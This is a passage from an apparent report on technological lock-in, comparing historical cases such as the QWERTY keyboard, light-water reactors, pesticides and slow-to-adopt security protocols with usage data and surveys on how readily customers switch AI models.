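Favouring one company's storage service mainly causes vendor lock-in. Catal and colleagues also cite Gu and others (2025), who argue that AI models tend to use popular software libraries and overlook equally good ones that are less well known. This tendency may be more relevant to architecture lock-in, because a coding agent that had it would favour the existing tools for transformers, whoever owned them. Catal and colleagues did not test choices between AI architectures, but a similar experiment could test them by offering coding agents two equally suitable sets of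 tools, one familiar and one new.

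## Historical cases: keyboards, reactors, pesticides and insecure software

No experimenter sets the payoffs in historical cases, so anyone who alleges lock-in has to show that the technology people kept was worse than the alternative. It also matters whether early adoption delayed a switch, how much switching would have cost, and what ended the lock-in or kept it going. The evidence on these four questions is much better for some cases than for others.

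### Keyboards

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners had developed the layout by 1873 for a machine whose typebars swung upwards and jammed if they collided. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam. The "Ideal" keyboard on these rivals had the letters DHIATENSOR in its home row, which are enough to write over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

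David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY machines. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists would have had to relearn a skill, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. Few employers had a reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another job.

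David argued that the market had chosen badly, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a later rival, the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in 1936. In those experiments, faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the records in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. Their shorter account for Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the main tests.

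| Test | Typists who learned Dvorak | Result | Typists who had extra QWERTY training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 | Rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours | 18, who improved by 28% from 29 words a minute |
| General Services Administration (GSA), 1956 | 10 | Needed more than 100 hours to regain their old speed | 10 of matching skill, who then improved faster than the Dvorak group |
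| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 | 2.6% faster than their old speed after 104 hours | None |

The Navy reported a gain of 75% for the Dvorak group and 28% for the QWERTY group, an unreliable comparison because the experimenters scored the groups differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted some of the early improvement as part of the starting speed. The Navy's report also does not explain how the experimenters chose the QWERTY typists, or whether those typists, too, had newly overhauled machines.

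Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Undoing it would raise that gain from 28% to at most about 55%, still less than the Dvorak group's 75%. The averaging at the end hid some further improvement, but nobody can tell how much. The scoring therefore may not explain the whole difference. The more serious objections are that the groups may not have been comparable and that, according to Earle Strong, who ran the later GSA test, Dvorak himself conducted the Navy experiment while he owned the patent.

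The GSA test is better evidence because it gave both groups further training. Once the ten Dvorak typists had regained their old QWERTY speeds, they improved more slowly than the ten who had stayed with QWERTY, and Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining. Twenty typists is a small sample, however, and all of them already knew QWERTY, so the test doesn't show which layout a beginner should learn.

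The evidence on beginners is worse. Dvorak and his colleagues compared seventh- and eighth-graders at a university's laboratory school with students at ordinary high schools, but the two groups took different tests and had lessons of different lengths. New typists start every year with nothing to unlearn, so a society that had picked the wrong keyboard could have switched by teaching them a better one. No test in this literature settles whether they would have benefited.

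If the Navy's figures were right, the refusal to switch would be hard to explain. An employer who recovered the cost of retraining in ten days would profit even if the typist resigned a month later, so the portability of skills that David points to would not have deterred employers. Liebowitz and Margolis put the implied return at 2,200% a year and ask why no large typing pool took it. Portable skills could explain the refusal only if the gain was small and slow. If Western Electric's figure of a 2.6% speed gain is right, someone who types for 500 hours a year would save about 13 hours a year and take about eight years to recover 104 hours of training.

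Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute that early adoption made QWERTY the standard. In the usual story, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, beat a rival who used another keyboard at Cincinnati in July 1888. But newspapers of the time reported many such contests. Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes in February 1889 on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard. When McGurrin won in New York with 95.8 words a minute, the runner-up managed 95.2. Manufacturers also ran placement services for typists, so the maker of a faster keyboard could have supplied offices with people trained to use it.

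These contests show that other layouts had a chance to compete, though the results also depended on the champions' skill and their machines. They don't show how well an ordinary typist would have done on the Ideal layout, the relevant alternative in the 1890s.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that QWERTY suited the machine it was designed for very well. On Sholes's typewriter, jams came mainly from typing two letters in a row whose typebars hung next to each other. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, such pairs would occur 146 times with the 1873 layout, about once in a thousand words, and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine, about once in 61 words. Contrary to a popular myth, Sholes did not set out to slow typists down, and his letters show that he worried about speed.

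That advantage shrank once typewriters with a different mechanism, which let typists see what they were typing, took over from about 1900, but the layout survived. Galbraith and Kay attribute this to its continuing merits, such as the way common groups of letters alternate between the hands, but they checked only the ten most frequent pairs and the five most frequent triples. In an earlier paper, *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay found strong support for the view that QWERTY's development was path dependent. The two findings are compatible because a layout can owe its survival to the order of events and still be about as good as its rivals.

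Anyone can now switch a computer to Dvorak for free, but hardly anyone does. Liebowitz and Margolis, like Galbraith and Kay, take this as a sign that the alternatives offer too little. It is fairly good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one, because the main obstacle was always the practice rather than the hardware, and learning Dvorak still takes the hundred hours it took in 1956.

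If an AI supplier changed the network behind its existing interface, its engineers would have skills to relearn, but its customers would not.

### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argues that engineers considered other designs superior, but that this one dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate the market in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

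The Navy wanted a compact engine for submarines. It also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* but replaced it with a water-cooled one within a few years. Compactness matters much less on land, but by the time utilities wanted reactors, American firms had more experience with light-water reactors than with any other design. Puffert adds that during the Cold War the American government cared more about quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear energy than about finding the most efficient design.

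From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, expecting to profit from later orders. Katz and Shapiro's model predicts this behavior from a technology's owner. Engineers gained experience with light water from each plant, but not with rival designs. At the end of the 1960s France abandoned its own gas-cooled design and adopted light water.

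The same could happen with AI if the needs of a few early buyers determined the design that everyone else inherited. The causal story for this historical case is stronger than the one about McGurrin and his typewriter, but it is still unclear whether the world lost anything as a result.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Report Finds That 'Advanced' Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better* (2021) announced a review of sodium-cooled, high-temperature gas-cooled and molten-salt-fuelled reactors. The group compared these designs with light-water reactors on safety and security, the risk of nuclear proliferation and terrorism, and how efficiently they use uranium. It found them no better overall and in some respects significantly worse. In *UCS Perspectives on NRC Licensing of Advanced Reactors and Fuels*, Lyman (2021) told the US nuclear regulator that the group's research did not support the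 claim that any of these designs had greater safety margins.

The Union of Concerned Scientists is an advocacy group that has long criticised the nuclear industry, but it has no obvious reason to favour established reactors over new ones. Its finding weakens the claim that light water is a clear case of an inferior technology winning. It doesn't refute Cowan, though, because he is concerned with what the alternatives might have become. Light water has received most of the money and operating experience for sixty years, so one would expect its rivals to look unready whether or not they could have become better than it.

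Britain provides a partial test, because its government kept building gas-cooled reactors for decades. The results were poor. Construction of the Dungeness B station began in 1965, but it did not supply electricity until 1983. However, Britain built only a small number of these reactors, to several different designs, so they never had the long production run that benefited light water. Canada did better with reactors cooled by heavy water, which it still uses, but it sold few abroad. The experience of these two countries does not settle whether a neglected design would have been cheaper or safer with equal support.

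Moving away from light-water reactors would have been very expensive. A new reactor type needs its own fuel supply, trained operators, and demonstration plants that take years to build. The Union of Concerned Scientists expected the alternatives to take decades to reach reliable commercial operation. Safety rules have also been developed around light-water reactors, which makes other types more expensive to license. Lyman opposed the regulator's plans to relax those rules for new designs, arguing that nothing about the designs justified it. An AI regulator could face the same problem. Tests written for transformers might be hard for a different architecture to pass, but if the regulator waived them because developers said the architecture was safer, it would lose the means of checking that claim.

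### Pesticides

Farmers took up DDT and other synthetic insecticides quickly after 1945 because they were cheap and killed pests at once. The main alternative is integrated pest management, in which farmers monitor their fields, protect the insects that eat pests, and spray only when the expected damage justifies it. In *Sprayed to Death*, Cowan and Gunby (1996) ask why most farmers stayed with routine spraying.

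Part of their answer is a network effect between neighbouring farms. Insecticide drifts from one field to the next and kills the predators that a neighbour's integrated pest management depends on. Predatory insects also move between fields, so a farmer gains when the neighbours protect them too. One farmer in the middle of a sprayed valley may find integrated pest management impossible, even if it would serve the whole valley better. Farmers also learn from those nearby, so they learn little about integrated pest management where nobody has tried it.

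Spraying also creates demand for more spraying. Once the pests' predators are dead, the pests multiply faster, and a farmer who stops spraying may lose a harvest before the predators return. This switching cost grows with use. AI tools might create a similar one if firms that automated their checking no longer employed anyone who could do it by hand.

Both the lock-in to pesticides and the escapes from it were local. According to Puffert's account of Cowan and Gunby's work, invasions by new pests and the spread of pesticide resistance could upset the lock-in. Cotton growers in Texas, for example, had to change their methods in the late 1960s after the tobacco budworm became resistant to the insecticides they relied on. Governments sometimes forced a change as well. After repeated outbreaks of the brown planthopper, which survived insecticides that killed its predators, Indonesia banned 57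 insecticides for use on rice in 1986 and then phased out its pesticide subsidies.

Whether integrated pest management is better than spraying on fixed dates depends on the crop, the pest and whose interests are counted. It takes more knowledge and attention, and a farmer with a serious outbreak may still do best to spray. Some of its benefits go to field workers and people who drink the water downstream. Farmers would have too little reason to consider these people even if every neighbour were willing to coordinate, so not all routine spraying is evidence of lock-in.

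Texas growers switched because their old method had stopped working, not because someone had shown them a better one. If an AI architecture harmed outsiders but still served its customers well, those customers would not have the same reason to switch.

### Software that ships before it is secure

Software is the closest precedent for AI. It is easy to copy, it depends on tools and standards that many firms share, and much of the damage from its flaws falls on people who had no part in choosing it. It is also a less contested case than keyboards or reactors, because people rarely dispute that a program with fewer security holes is better, other things being equal, though they do disagree about the cost of the improvement.

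Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security Is Hard*, explains why the firms that come to dominate software markets tend to start with insecure products. Network effects, high development costs and switching costs mean that one firm can take most of a market, so being early is very valuable. A firm that spends another year on security may lose the market to a rival. While it is competing for the market, a firm also needs other companies to write programs for its platform. Security checks make their work harder, so the firm leaves the checks out or shifts the burden to users. Once it dominates the market, it can go back and fix the product.

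The effect can be large even if customers care about security. Suppose a product would earn 100 if its maker won the market, and a year of security work would raise this to 110. If the delay also cut the maker's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, its expected earnings would fall from 60 to 44. The maker would ship at once, and every rival would have the same reason to.

Microsoft's history fits the argument. Windows ran on the great majority of personal computers when Bill Gates told employees in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features. In 2004 an update to Windows XP turned its firewall on by default. But Gates acted after a series of damaging worms (programs that spread on their own between computers), so an increase in attacks may explain the timing just as well as the end of the race does. Microsoft could use updates to improve security on computers already running Windows,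 so customers did not have to switch systems, but users bore the losses from the years before.

An AI developer could follow the same course if it can fix its safety problems within its current architecture. If the architecture itself causes the problems, market success would give the developer money for a replacement but also many customers who depend on the old design.

### Internet protocols

Nobody owns the internet's basic protocols, so no firm could push out a repair as Microsoft did. The domain name system translates names, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical addresses of computers. It originally had no way to show that an answer was genuine, so an attacker who forged one could send the bank's customers to a false site. Engineers published the first version of a fix, DNSSEC, in 1997. The owner of a domain adds a digital signature to its records, and the servers that look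 up addresses for users check the signature.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, explain why such remedies spread slowly. Signatures protect nobody until domains have them and servers check them, so whichever side adopts first bears the cost without any benefit until the other follows.

Suppose that signing a domain costs its owner 1 and would be worth 4 if every server checked signatures. The owner gains by signing once more than a quarter of users are behind servers that check. Suppose also that checking costs a server's operator 1 and would be worth 3 if every domain were signed. The operator gains by checking once more than a third of domains are signed. If both shares start at zero, owners don't sign and operators don't check, although both would gain from full adoption. If signing is worth only 1 to the owner, because most of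 the benefit goes to customers, the owner has no reason to sign even when every server checks.

The internet's central directory has had signatures since 2010. Yet in measurements from around 2024 by APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, only about a third of the world's users were behind servers that check these signatures. Verisign, which runs the .com directory, counted signatures on roughly one in twenty .com domains. Checking has spread much further than signing. A few large operators can switch on checking for millions of people at a time, whereas signing needs action by or for every domain, and a mistake can make a site unreachable.

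The low figures may have causes other than lock-in. Some engineers consider DNSSEC too fragile for the protection it gives, particularly now that web browsers can detect a false site through HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and verifies the site's identity. HTTPS spread much faster than DNSSEC. Its share of pages loaded in Google's Chrome browser rose from less than half in 2015 to around 95% by about 2020.

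Ozment and Schechter's reasoning suggests why. An online shop that adopted HTTPS protected its customers' card numbers at once, because browsers had supported HTTPS since the 1990s. For other sites the benefit was less obvious, but from late 2015 the non-profit service Let's Encrypt issued the necessary certificates free and automated their installation. In 2018 Chrome began to label pages without HTTPS "not secure", which gave site owners a reason of their own to switch.

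A safer AI architecture would have a better chance of being adopted if it resembled HTTPS. It would need to give the first adopter some benefit before others switched. It would also help if a few firms stood between the technology and its users, as browser makers do, though such firms could also hold a change back.

### Memory-safe languages

A large share of the most serious security flaws in software come from the programming languages C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it should not access. Attackers exploit such errors to take control. Rust, first released in a stable version in 2015, prevents most of them by checking the code before it runs. Programmers have been slow to switch because they know the older languages, and because operating systems, browsers and libraries contain many millions of lines written in them.

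Google partly escaped while leaving most of that code alone, mainly by writing new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Programmers find and fix flaws in old code over time, so the remaining flaws are concentrated in recent code. Writing new code in a memory-safe language therefore removes much more of the risk than the new code's share of all code would suggest.

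The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the percentage didn't fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common. Other security work at Google during those years must have contributed, so the change of language doesn't explain the whole decline.

Rust code can work alongside C and C++ in one program, so developers could replace the older code gradually, whereas a railway can't change its gauge one rail at a time. In the terms of Choi and Thum's model, Rust was compatible with the older languages, and early users lost little by starting with the wrong one.

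But the old code is still there, and until recently rewriting a large program meant years of work with little to show customers. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs and builds JavaScript applications, reported that AI agents had helped him port 535,496 lines of it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. If a programmer working alone had ported 500 lines a day, the job would have taken more than four years. Zig leaves much of the work of preventing memory errors to the programmer.

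This is one project, reported by the person who ran it. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025 and has a commercial interest in the result. Porting also suits AI agents well, because they can use the old program as a guide and compare the new one with it. The new version may not be safer, however quickly it was written, since Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protection in marked passages, and a close translation might need many such passages. Somebody also has to maintain the new code, and the people who knew the old code must learn it.

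Even so, the port is important evidence about switching costs. Economists' models treat the cost of moving as fixed or as rising with the installed base. If AI agents can rewrite in days what once took years, even a firm with a very large installed base of code might be able to afford to switch. The present AI architecture would then make it cheaper to replace parts of the system around it, such as the libraries and agent tools written for it. Coding models tend to choose familiar libraries, which would hinder such replacement when they write something new, but less so when a person tells them which library to move to.

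Making software easier to rewrite would not have solved the problem with DNSSEC, because most of the difficulty is in getting separate parties to act. It also would not bring back the pest-eating insects a farmer has lost.

### Why famous cases can't give the frequency

David wrote in 1985 that his story of the QWERTY keyboard was only illustrative and did not establish "how much of the world works this way". He believed there were many more cases like it. The cases that have since become famous can't confirm this, because people remember them for the alleged lock-in.

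The distortion could be very large. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 technical standards are harmfully locked in, and that historians write about ten of those and five of the other 980. Two-thirds of the published cases would then be harmful, although the true share is 2%. Examples of successful replacement are also selective. Liebowitz and Margolis chose theirs, including personal computers replacing mainframes and Windows replacing DOS, to support an argument.

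Some harmful cases of lock-in never appear on any list because researchers abandoned the better design before it worked. The famous cases could therefore exaggerate how often lock-in happens, or leave out the cases where it was most complete.

A fairer count would start with a list made before anyone knew the results, such as every security protocol the internet's standards body published in a given decade. It would then record which ones people adopted, how long adoption took and whether the unsuccessful ones deserved to succeed. The list could include both DNSSEC and HTTPS.

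## Usage records and surveys: how easily customers change AI models

Usage records from the AI market cover all of a service's customers, whether or not any of them get locked in, unlike collections of famous historical cases. These customers already face a small version of the choice in Choi and Thum's model. They pick an AI model and build things around it, and within months a better one is on sale. Usage records suggest that customers switch easily, yet most executives surveyed say switching is difficult.

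### Leaders that last a few months

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined records from two services that sell access to AI models. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Microsoft's Azure cloud service hosts a smaller selection, and its customers are probably larger and better established. Both services measure usage in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft, and another works partly for Amazon.

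On OpenRouter, the ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens that month. The same ten had handled about 30% in September and none in February, when none of them was out yet. The leading company changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's rose to just over 40% by midyear, and xAI gained rapidly from late August with a popular coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis describe the same turnover in the 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of their paper, which uses only the OpenRouter data.

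AI models also overtake each other in capability more often than they used to. On an index that combines eight benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. Starting in spring 2024, Anthropic and Google briefly took the lead. OpenAI then made a large jump with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Since then, the lead has changed more often and by smaller margins.

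Much of the switching between models is between those of the same company. According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users sharply away from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly affected demand for other companies' models at the time. Use of Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly without immediately reducing use of other models by much, so its rivals' shares fell mainly because total use grew.

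OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than almost anyone else. They reach every model through the same interface, so a developer can try a new one by changing the model name in the request. Many of these customers are start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage. Hospitals and banks probably switch more slowly. MIT FutureTech found that even on OpenRouter, older models often keep users after newer ones appear. Testing a replacement may take more work than it seems to, or users may simply prefer the model they have.

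Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated how customers responded to prices between August 2025 and February 2026. The models were either open-weight, meaning their developers had published the weights, or proprietary. When the price of a product rose by 10%, demand for a typical rival of the same kind rose by about 1.3%, and demand for a rival of the other kind rose by less than 0.1%. Customers therefore don't treat all models as interchangeable, even where switching takes almost no technical work. Lisk's statistical model divided the market only in this way, so some other division could matter more.

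### Firms and users that stay with one model

Multihoming, or using several competing suppliers at once, should make lock-in less likely because a customer who already uses a second supplier can shift work to it. Demirer and colleagues used the Azure records to count how many models each firm used in a month. The share of firms using only one fell from more than 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half by mid-2025. But most firms that used at least two models in June 2025 put over 90% of their usage into a single model. The economists conclude that most of these firms were experimenting with other models rather than relying on them.

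These figures count models, not suppliers. A firm that used two sizes of OpenAI's GPT, or upgraded from one version to another halfway through the month, appears as a user of several models. But a firm that used GPT on Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only one, because Azure did not yet offer Anthropic's models. The Azure records are therefore good evidence that firms concentrate their work on one model at a time, but weak evidence about how much they depend on one company.

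In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter to study which users stay. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. They grouped users by the month they started using a model and checked who came back. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later. Users who started with these models in later months left faster. No group stayed with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick.

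Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the first model to handle a difficult task wins customers who then build their systems around it and have little reason to switch. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. If they are right, the effect is a form of lock-in that depends on the order of events, much as in Arthur's model.

The records fit other explanations equally well. People who try a model in its first weeks are probably keener than those who come later, and would use it longer even if switching were easy. Someone who upgraded from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 counts as having left, though Anthropic kept the customer. Even in the most loyal groups, about 60% of users left within five months. Some DeepSeek users left and later returned, which would be surprising if switching were hard.

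### Market shares can change without anybody switching

Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the market for AI model services became less concentrated between early 2023 and early 2026. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the usual measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, the equivalent of going from about two equal-sized companies to nearly five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months.

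Du names no source for the market shares, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Du also classes the market as only moderately concentrated, using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The market still exceeds 1,800, the threshold in the guidelines that American competition authorities adopted in 2023. Most of the fall in concentration came before 2025, which is consistent with Demirer and colleagues' finding that concentration on OpenRouter showed little trend during 2025, even as the leading companies changed places.

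A company can lose a large share of a growing market without losing any customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares usage of closed models (whose weights are not public) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with all usage on OpenRouter.

| Week beginning | All usage, trillion tokens | Closed models from the four companies, trillion tokens | Their share |
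|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, the four companies' share fell by 39 percentage points, even though usage of their closed models nearly tripled, because usage of everything else grew more than fifteenfold. We can't tell from these totals how much of the change came from customers switching and how much from new customers and new tasks.

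OpenRouter's usage in January 2025 was less than 1% of its usage in July 2026. In Choi and Thum's model, growth on this scale would weaken early users' influence on later users' choices. Part of this growth came from OpenRouter gaining market share, so the whole market must have grown more slowly.

Prices give a rough idea of what switching costs. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025 in which closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. The open models achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet the closed ones kept roughly 80% of the usage. (Estimates of these shares vary. Demirer and colleagues put the open models' share at 45% by August 2025.)

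At those prices, a customer who uses a billion tokens a month would save just under $20,000 a year by moving to an open model. A few weeks of an engineer's time could cost that much. A customer who uses a hundred times as many tokens would save almost $2 million and could afford a long migration. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Smaller customers may stay because of the cost of moving, or because the last 10% of performance is worth the price to them.

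### What customers say

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of AI chat services in late 2025. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers, 82% said they had actively used two or more services in the past six months, and the average was 2.8. The researchers conclude that people treat the services as interchangeable and that switching costs are negligible.

However, they did not measure switching costs. They recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, and four in five respondents used AI daily, so other users may be less willing to try different services. Their counts imply that 158 of the 170 had used ChatGPT, which suggests that most had added other services to it rather than replacing it. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users asked what they would do if the price rose by 25%, 20% said they would switch to a competitor and 44% said they would keep their plan.

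In a survey of 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries, however, 71% said it would be difficult to switch their primary AI vendor or model, according to the trade publication IDM. IBM's Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics conducted the survey between February and April 2026 for a study called *The Calculus of AI Sovereignty*. The phrase "vendor or model" combines two very different changes. A company may find it easy to replace one OpenAI model with another and very hard to leave OpenAI, or the reverse if its tests suit only one model.

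Many of the executives were also estimating the difficulty of a switch they had not tried. IDM reports that 91% said they did not fully understand how their organisation depended on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. Hidden dependencies could make switching even harder than they expect, but executives who don't know what would break may also overestimate the risk.

Many of the companies that warn about lock-in sell ways to avoid it. IBM sells software and services for managing AI from several suppliers. Zapier, which sells software that connects other applications, surveyed executives at organisations with paid AI contracts. One of Zapier's engineers recommends systems in which changing a model "doesn't mean rebuilding everything around it", eCommerceNews reports. These companies know the practical problems well, but they benefit if customers believe the problems are serious.

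### Adding a supplier and replacing one

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) brings together surveys by two venture capital firms. In January 2026, a16z found that 81 of 100 executives at very large companies were using three or more model families, in testing or production, up from 68% in mid-2025. Menlo Ventures found that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Both firms have a financial interest, as a16z has invested in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic.

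Costa, who works in IT services, concludes that large companies add AI suppliers but rarely replace them, because different models are good at different tasks. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, originally used only OpenAI's models. In 2025 it tested others on legal tasks and found that seven models beat its original system, including three from developers other than OpenAI. It now sends each task to whichever model does it best.

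The 11% figure doesn't show why the other teams stayed. They may have been satisfied, or they may have wanted to leave and found it too expensive. Adding a supplier also takes work. According to Costa, each one needs a separate security review and data agreement, and supplies its usage records in its own format.

Adding a supplier helps against vendor lock-in even if the company never leaves the old one, because it improves the company's bargaining position. It does much less to reduce the harm from an unsafe architecture. If a company adds a safer system but, like the Azure firms that used several models, gives more than 90% of its work to the old one, less than a tenth of the work becomes safer. Multihoming (using several suppliers at once) would still help the safer system's developer win a first trial, which can be the hardest step if customers are reluctant to move first.

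### Models change faster than the systems around them

Usage records and surveys of executives differ partly because they measure different things. OpenRouter records requests, and a developer can send the next request to another model. An executive considering a switch has to think about everything the company has built around the model.

Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026) lists parts of an AI system that may work with only one provider, including the instructions that define an agent, its tools, its memory of past work, the tests that check it, and the rules that restrict it. Stacklok sells tools for connecting AI agents to other software, so it too has an interest in the subject. Taboga adds the passwords and permissions that let an agent enter other systems. Companies have to set these up even when they use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting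 models to tools.

An insurer could try another model on a batch of old claims in an afternoon. It might then need months to check that the new model rejects the right claims, approve its access to customer records, and satisfy the auditors. AI agents that can port code with little effort would help with the tools, but the insurer would still have to do the testing and get the approvals.

These costs also depend on how much the new system differs from the old one.

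| What the customer changes | What the customer probably has to redo | Evidence from the market |
|---|---|---|
| To a newer model from the same company | Some tests and instructions | 66% of teams did this in a year |
| To another company's model | Tests, instructions, contracts, permissions and sometimes tools and memory | 11% of teams changed provider in a year |
| To a new architecture behind the same interface | Tests and instructions | Reasoning models are a partial example |
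| To an architecture that needs a different interface | Most of the above, as well as the surrounding software and working methods | No clear example |

### Whether user data creates a network effect

AI companies may also keep customers by learning from them. A company with more users collects more data, which may help it build a better model and attract still more users. If this effect were strong, an early leader would be hard to catch.

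Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that user data has become less important. Until late 2024, developers improved their best models mainly by training them on more human-written text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in virtual environments that automatically check the model's answers. A developer therefore needs engineers who can build good environments more than it needs many users. Goldstein and Salib add that other developers can match the best model about six months later at a fraction of the cost.

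The argument is plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, but weaker for tasks that people judge, such as advising a customer or drafting a letter. Usage data can also help a developer decide which environments to build, because it shows what customers want agents to do and where the agents fail. Taboga counts customers' conversations and corrections among the advantages of established companies, since rivals cannot easily buy this data.

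Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, distinguish between learning across customers and learning from one customer's repeated use. When a company learns across customers, each can benefit from the others' data, as in a network effect. When it learns from one customer, for example by remembering how that customer likes reports written, the benefit is closer to a switching cost, because the customer loses it by leaving.

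The advantage of having more users also depends on whether later conversations improve a model as much as earlier ones. Suppose the first million conversations improve a model by 10 points and the second million by 1. A company with two million conversations is then only 1 point ahead of a rival with one million. If the second million added another 10 points, the rival would have much more trouble catching up.

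Market shares are evidence against a very strong network effect. OpenAI had by far the most users in early 2023, yet Du reports that its share almost halved in three years. A weaker effect could still exist, because OpenAI might have lost more without its data.

Rivals may also get some of the benefit of a leader's data by training on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, as Taboga recounts, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody has settled whether the accusations are true. Taboga also doubts that a distilled copy would do well on long tasks, since it learns the original's answers but not how to recover from its own mistakes. A copy with an independent one in a thousand chance of error at each step would have a 63% chance of making at least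 one error in a thousand steps.

Even a large data advantage would mainly protect the company that holds the data. Anthropic or OpenAI could train a different kind of network on the same conversations and in the same virtual environments, as long as the network could act in them. User data therefore does little to protect the transformer from being replaced. But a new company with a safer architecture might be unable to compete unless it found a partner with data or could manage without the data.

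### What a successor could inherit through a common interface

Most switches in these records are between large transformers with similar interfaces, so the records measure vendor lock-in rather than architecture lock-in.

Reasoning models are the partial example in the table. Developers had to change how they trained and ran their models, but customers could still send text requests and get text answers. Demirer and colleagues note that some providers began to charge separately for the text a model produces while reasoning. Customers also had to accept slower answers, but they did not have to rebuild their software. The change affected one layer of the architecture, the training method, and the underlying network remained a transformer.

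In the price list that Du collected from OpenRouter in March 2026, the cheapest models cost one cent per million tokens and come from Liquid, a company whose networks depart from the standard transformer. Customers can call them in the same way as any other model on the site. This is evidence that a common interface can work with a different architecture, but because the models are small, it is not evidence that large customers would move their main work to one.

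A safer successor could therefore win existing customers quickly if it accepted the same requests, used the same tools and returned the same kind of answers. Customers would still have to test it, perhaps more thoroughly than a new transformer, because their experience of how transformers fail might not apply.

The common interface may become less useful as agents take on longer tasks. An agent that works for days needs a record of what it has already done. Mozilla AI warns in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* that AI developers increasingly keep such records in their own systems, in a form that customers cannot move. If so, a customer might be able to send requests to a different model but would lose the work in progress. Mozilla AI is building a competing product that keeps the records under the customer's control.

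A successor architecture might also be safer because it worked differently. It might require a formal description of what it was allowed to do, stop for human approval at certain steps, or return a proof with each answer. Software written for today's models would have no way to handle these features. A developer could add a layer that translated between the new system and the old interface, but customers who switched would lose much of the safety benefit if that layer filled in the permissions automatically or discarded the proof.

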